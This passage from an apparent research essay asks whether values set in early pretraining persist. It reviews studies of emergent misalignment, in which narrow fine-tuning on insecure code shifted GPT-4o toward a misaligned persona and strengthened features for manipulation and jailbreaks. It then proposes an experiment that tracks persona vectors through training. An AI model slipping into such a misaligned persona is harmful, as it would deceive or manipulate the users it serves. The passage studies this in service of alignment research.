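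These findings support the premise that representations last and control behaviour, but they count against the conclusion that values last too. GPT-4o had been a well-behaved assistant, but a small amount of fine-tuning changed its default persona because the alternative was still available. If representations of bad characters last, they make good behaviour easier to undo.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm, roleplay and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. Most of the 200 features that strengthened most and the 200 that weakened most had no clear connection with alignment, so changes in persona features may be only part of what happened.

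Aydin and colleagues could reply that these models had ordinary pretraining, in which bad characters are common, and that a model trained on good values from the start would have far fewer of them to bring out. In the closest available test, Tice and colleagues found that adding examples of well-behaved AI during pretraining did not protect against emergent misalignment. But they did not remove bad characters from the rest of the text or rewrite everything from one point of view, so the full proposal remains untested.

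Some critics also doubt that the persona account explains as much as it seems to. In the online discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter argued that the theory would have fitted the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory could also have explained a model that stayed well-behaved after learning to write it. Marks replied that the training examples were not typical mistakes, because about a sixth of them inserted an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file. The commenter still wanted predictions made in advance, which is reasonable for a theory that developers might use to choose training data.

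There are also reasons to doubt that post-training will always leave personas in place. Marks and colleagues warn that representations reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case interpretability research would overstate how much models reuse pretrained representations. They also expect that much longer post-training could teach models goals that don't belong to any persona. Another commenter predicted that extensive reinforcement learning would gradually distort the Assistant itself. Marks and colleagues reported in February 2026 that their theory had not become noticeably less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they based this on impression rather than measurement.

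### An experiment that could decide the question

The missing experiment would train models that differ only in their early data and follow them through post-training. It could use the public setup and synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues. Four versions would separate early from late effects: one with documents about well-behaved AI in the first 10% of the run, one with the same documents in the last 10%, one with them in both periods and one with none. The first 10% would be about 55 billion tokens, which includes the point where persona vectors first appeared in Olmo 3.

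The early and late versions should see the same number of synthetic tokens, and all other text should come in the same order. Each version would need several seeds. Tice and colleagues estimate about 20,000 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, for each of their runs, so four versions with three seeds each would take about 240,000 hours. Smaller models would need less compute but might be less informative.

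Researchers would save checkpoints throughout pretraining and after each post-training stage, and measure three things:

- *Behaviour*: choices on scenarios that the synthetic documents do not cover, along with open-ended conversations.
- *Direction*: the cosine between persona vectors from different versions and checkpoints. All the vectors should come from the same fixed text.
- *Default activation*: the value of *D* on ordinary requests, along with the ranking of prompts by how strongly they activate the direction.

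The post-training should include reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues left out. It should also be run in two versions, one that trains the behaviours being tested and one that doesn't. If an early difference survives only the second version, it lasted because the model wasn't trained against it. A final round of narrow misaligned fine-tuning would show whether models with good early data need more bad examples before they change.

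The main comparison, made after post-training, is between the version with early documents only and the version with none. In the table, "different" means that the results differ by more than the variation between seeds.

| Behaviour | Direction | Default activation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | Different | Early data set a lasting default, so the conclusion holds for this trait |
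| Same | Same | Same | The representation lasted but the early choice of values did not |
| Same | Different | Same | Early data changed how the model represents the trait, with no effect on its values |
| Different | Same | Same | Early values lasted, but through something other than the level of this direction, such as the prompts that activate it |

Researchers could run a smaller first test now, because Tice and colleagues have released their models. Computing *D* for the four existing versions, before and after post-training, would show whether their large differences in behaviour appear as differences in default activation. If they don't, persona vectors are probably the wrong tool for tracking values through training, however long the vectors last.
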